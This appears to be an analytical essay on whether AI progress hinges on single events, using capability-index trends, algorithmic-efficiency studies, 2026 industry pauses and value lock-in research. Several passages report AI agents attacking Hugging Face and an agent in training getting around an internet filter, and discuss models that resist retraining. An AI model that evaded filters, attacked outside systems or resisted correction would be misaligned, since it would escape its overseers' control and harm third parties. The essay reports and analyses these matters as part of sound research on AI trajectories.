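The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The highest score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability.

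Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar break in three of four measures of progress. A sudden jump followed by a steeper line fitted best. The jump on the index was nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

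Single releases have made little difference to the trend since then. By June 2026, thirteen reasoning models had set a record, and all scored within about 2.2 points of the trend line, or roughly eight weeks of progress. One reason is that the record is the best score from any of several companies. Suppose five companies' scores scatter around a shared trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the best of the five had never released its model, the record would be only about 2 points lower on average.

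OpenAI's models held the lead for about 80 per cent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, but this figure overstates the competition because it counts models rather than companies. Epoch's September 2026 data also show 17 changes, and in eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model.

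However, rivals matched each of OpenAI's ten record-setting reasoning models within 42 to 216 days, with a median of 108. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag looks longer when measured by score, because the average gap of 8 points would take nearly seven months to close at the rate at which the top score usually rises.

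Deleting every OpenAI model from the data gives a crude picture of how this history would have gone without the company. The record on 1 June 2026 would have been 157.7 instead of 161.7. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5 and would have set the record either way. A world without OpenAI might have differed much more, because other companies learned from its models that reasoning worked. Still, these data seem to fit the structural view better than the view that everything depends on one release.

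### A few inventions behind the curve

The causes of this progress are much less evenly spread. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the innovations responsible.

Researchers removed innovations from small language models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Most innovations had reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the innovations tested made the models 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects predicts a factor of 21.7, so some of the effects overlap.

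The researchers then compared Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, with LSTMs, an older type of network. The Transformer's advantage grew with computing power, from about 77-fold at 2017 budgets to several hundredfold at 2023 budgets. Another gain came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The table also shows how many years of growth in computing budgets would have had the same effect, using the rate of 4.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

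| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Equivalent growth in budgets |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 4.2 years |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 11 months |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 8 months |

On these figures, the Transformer contributed more than four years of growing budgets did. That would be the effect of never having the Transformer at all. Without its inventors, it might have arrived only a little later, because other researchers had been using its central mechanism, attention, since 2014, and many had reason to look for something better than an LSTM.

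In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that this was a mistake and that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. The mistake wasted more computing power as models grew, which gave developers a stronger reason to find it. Competition can correct an early error of this kind because the error makes models worse. But it gives developers no comparable reason to correct an early choice about values if models with different values perform equally well.

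The estimates are rough because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolations to much larger budgets. LSTMs might also have performed better with more tuning. The total comes to about 3,360 times, well short of 22,000. The study leaves out everything after 2023, including reasoning models.

Even so, it shows why a smooth curve is weak evidence against decisive events. If developers adopted the Transformer once and then only spent more on computing, their efficiency compared with LSTMs would still rise every year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used. Gundlach and colleagues put this growth at about 63 per cent a year for a recent version of the Transformer, although that version's advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold. Someone looking only at the yearly gains might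 conclude that many small improvements had produced them.

Researchers usually test ideas on small models, so they can miss the importance of an innovation like this at first, as happened with the bacteria's enabling mutation.

### The same date with a different winner

The index leaves out who controls the leading model and what values that model has, so its predictable record doesn't show that the long-run outcome is predictable. Similarly, in the two-sided logistic map, someone who recorded only the size of $y$ would find the same average in every history and miss its sign, the one early difference that lasts.

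The index data show a similar difference. Suppose an AI system could help its owner take lasting power once it reached a certain score. The table shows who would have reached various scores first, and when the trend line reached them.

| Score | First model to reach it | Company | Date | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | Early March 2025 |
| 147 | o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Late May 2025 |
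| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | Late October 2025 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Mid-December 2025 |
| 162 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Mid-June 2026 |

The trend predicts each date to within about five weeks but does not predict the company. A month's delay could have changed the winner in several rows. Even in hindsight the order is uncertain, because Epoch AI revises old scores as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in its July data but slightly behind in its September data.

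Being first may not matter much if a rival catches up three months later. It would matter enormously if the leader could use those months to pull away for good, as MacAskill expects might happen once AI systems do most AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. Economists usually model capability as

$$C = A \cdot T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used in training. A company whose AI systems suddenly found much better algorithms would then leap ahead. But past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version of that pattern, better algorithms stop helping until the company has enough computing power to use them. The leader would have to build or buy more chips first, giving its rivals time to respond. If those rivals could not afford as many chips, though, the same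 pattern would help the richest companies stay ahead.

### Pledges, pauses and calls to slow down

The decisions that might matter most are about whether to continue AI development at all. In September 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

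The pledge had lasted 29 months, but one case gives very little information about how long such pledges usually last. If they fail at a constant rate, this one is consistent with an average lifetime of anything from about eight months to almost a century. The exception for competitors is more informative, because the founders of Mechanize would predict it. A company that expects others to continue gains little safety by stopping alone.

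Companies did briefly pause some training later that year. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

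These pauses were too short to show up in the index. It usually rises about half a point in two weeks, while Epoch's 90 per cent prediction range for a record score in early September was almost 9 points wide. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, scored about 167, slightly above the trend. Much of Astra's training presumably came before the pause, so any effect would be easier to find in later models. The pauses may also have improved security, which the index doesn't measure.

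OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rivals have typically needed about three and a half months to match OpenAI's best models, so a much longer pause would probably change who leads. It would slow the whole field only if other developers also paused.

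On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown of a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed outside evaluators within AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and it doesn't limit how quickly the companies may proceed. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which could produce firmer rules or none.

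A slowdown of one or two years would amount to 14 to 28 points on the index, far more than any single release. But a delay changes the long-run outcome, rather than just postponing it, only if something important changes in the meantime. For example, researchers might learn how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, governments might find ways to check one another's systems, or an election might change who is in charge when AGI arrives.

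In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that many forecasters ignore this kind of resistance, extending current trends and assuming that society won't organise against them. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause conflict before the technology exists, and thinks development could then split into different paths or reverse. The pauses of 2026 fit the first part of his argument, since companies slowed down in response to alarming events. They are much weaker evidence for a reversal, and Jedlička describes how one could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

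### Feedback between people and language models

Early choices could also have lasting effects through the values people and AI systems learn from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with more confidence, and then learn from the people they have influenced. Replacing a model every few months would not break this loop, because the next model learns from the same people.

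In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people keep gathering evidence and tell the AI what they believe, and the AI tells them what everyone's beliefs add up to. They treat its answer as new evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Confidence that travels from the people to the AI and back returns multiplied by

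$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this number is below 1, recycled opinions never outweigh the new evidence, and the group eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the group settles on what its early evidence suggested. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1. If the number is 1.1, about half of the final belief depends on the first 15 rounds, no matter how many rounds follow.

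Qiu and colleagues prove that a group above the threshold has no chance of settling on the exact truth, but the error may be tiny. If 100 people have unbiased evidence and equal weights, the group's error would typically be about 2 per cent of the error in a single measurement, because the early rounds already combine more than a thousand measurements. The loop is much more dangerous if everyone starts with the same bias, since it would preserve a mistake that later evidence could have corrected.

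The researchers also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and the authority they trusted. The simulated people began with varied opinions on four topics from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. After 200 rounds, their opinions had gathered near one extreme. This shows convergence, but not necessarily path dependence. If every rerun on a topic ended at the same extreme, a bias in the language model would explain it better than early accidents. Unlike the simulated people, real people talk to one another and aren't instructed to trust a chatbot.

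Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They arranged the ideas from these conversations in a tree, with related ideas close together, and measured how widely people's messages ranged across it. They focused mainly on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

The diversity of these ideas fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, all three switches they could examine had a statistically significant downward effect on the trend. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two were significant.

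Even a clear fall would not show that people's values had changed, since people might ask a newer model about a narrower range of subjects. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides the human data it learned from. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised trials. One such trial could assign people to models with and without recent human feedback, then ask about their beliefs outside the chatbot. The study describes a plausible way for beliefs to reinforce themselves, but a year of conversations can't show whether the effect would last a century.

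### Signs that the period was closing

If one company were about to gain lasting control, its rivals should take longer and longer to match it. The median of 108 days is therefore more useful than the number of times the lead changes hands, which rises whenever a company improves its own model. A long lead alone would not be enough, since GPT-4 stayed ahead for roughly a year, as Epoch AI notes, and was still overtaken. A lead that kept growing for several years while rivals spent heavily to catch up would be much stronger evidence. Open-weight models should also fall further behind, unless the leader released one of its own.

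Values would have to pass from one generation of models to the next almost unchanged. Suppose a company releases three generations a year, and each keeps a fixed share of what was distinctive about the previous one's values.

| Share kept by each generation | Left after 10 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

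Values that looked almost constant from one release to the next could still disappear within a century. To last much longer, they would need something to correct the drift, such as an institution that AGI enforces.

*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes tests for individual models. It predicts that as models become more capable and more aware of their situation, their behaviour will suddenly become harder for developers to change. After that point, reversing a settled preference should increasingly damage a model's other abilities. It also predicts that later models will inherit settled traits. Researchers could check this by training new models with and without material from older ones and comparing the new models' values.

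A model that resists retraining would not by itself settle the long-term future if its developer could delete it and train another. The evidence that early decisions were becoming permanent would be stronger if people who wanted AI systems with different values no longer had the computing power or legal authority to build them, or could no longer shut the old systems down. In 2026 companies could still replace their models, stop training runs and abandon their own pledges within a few years.
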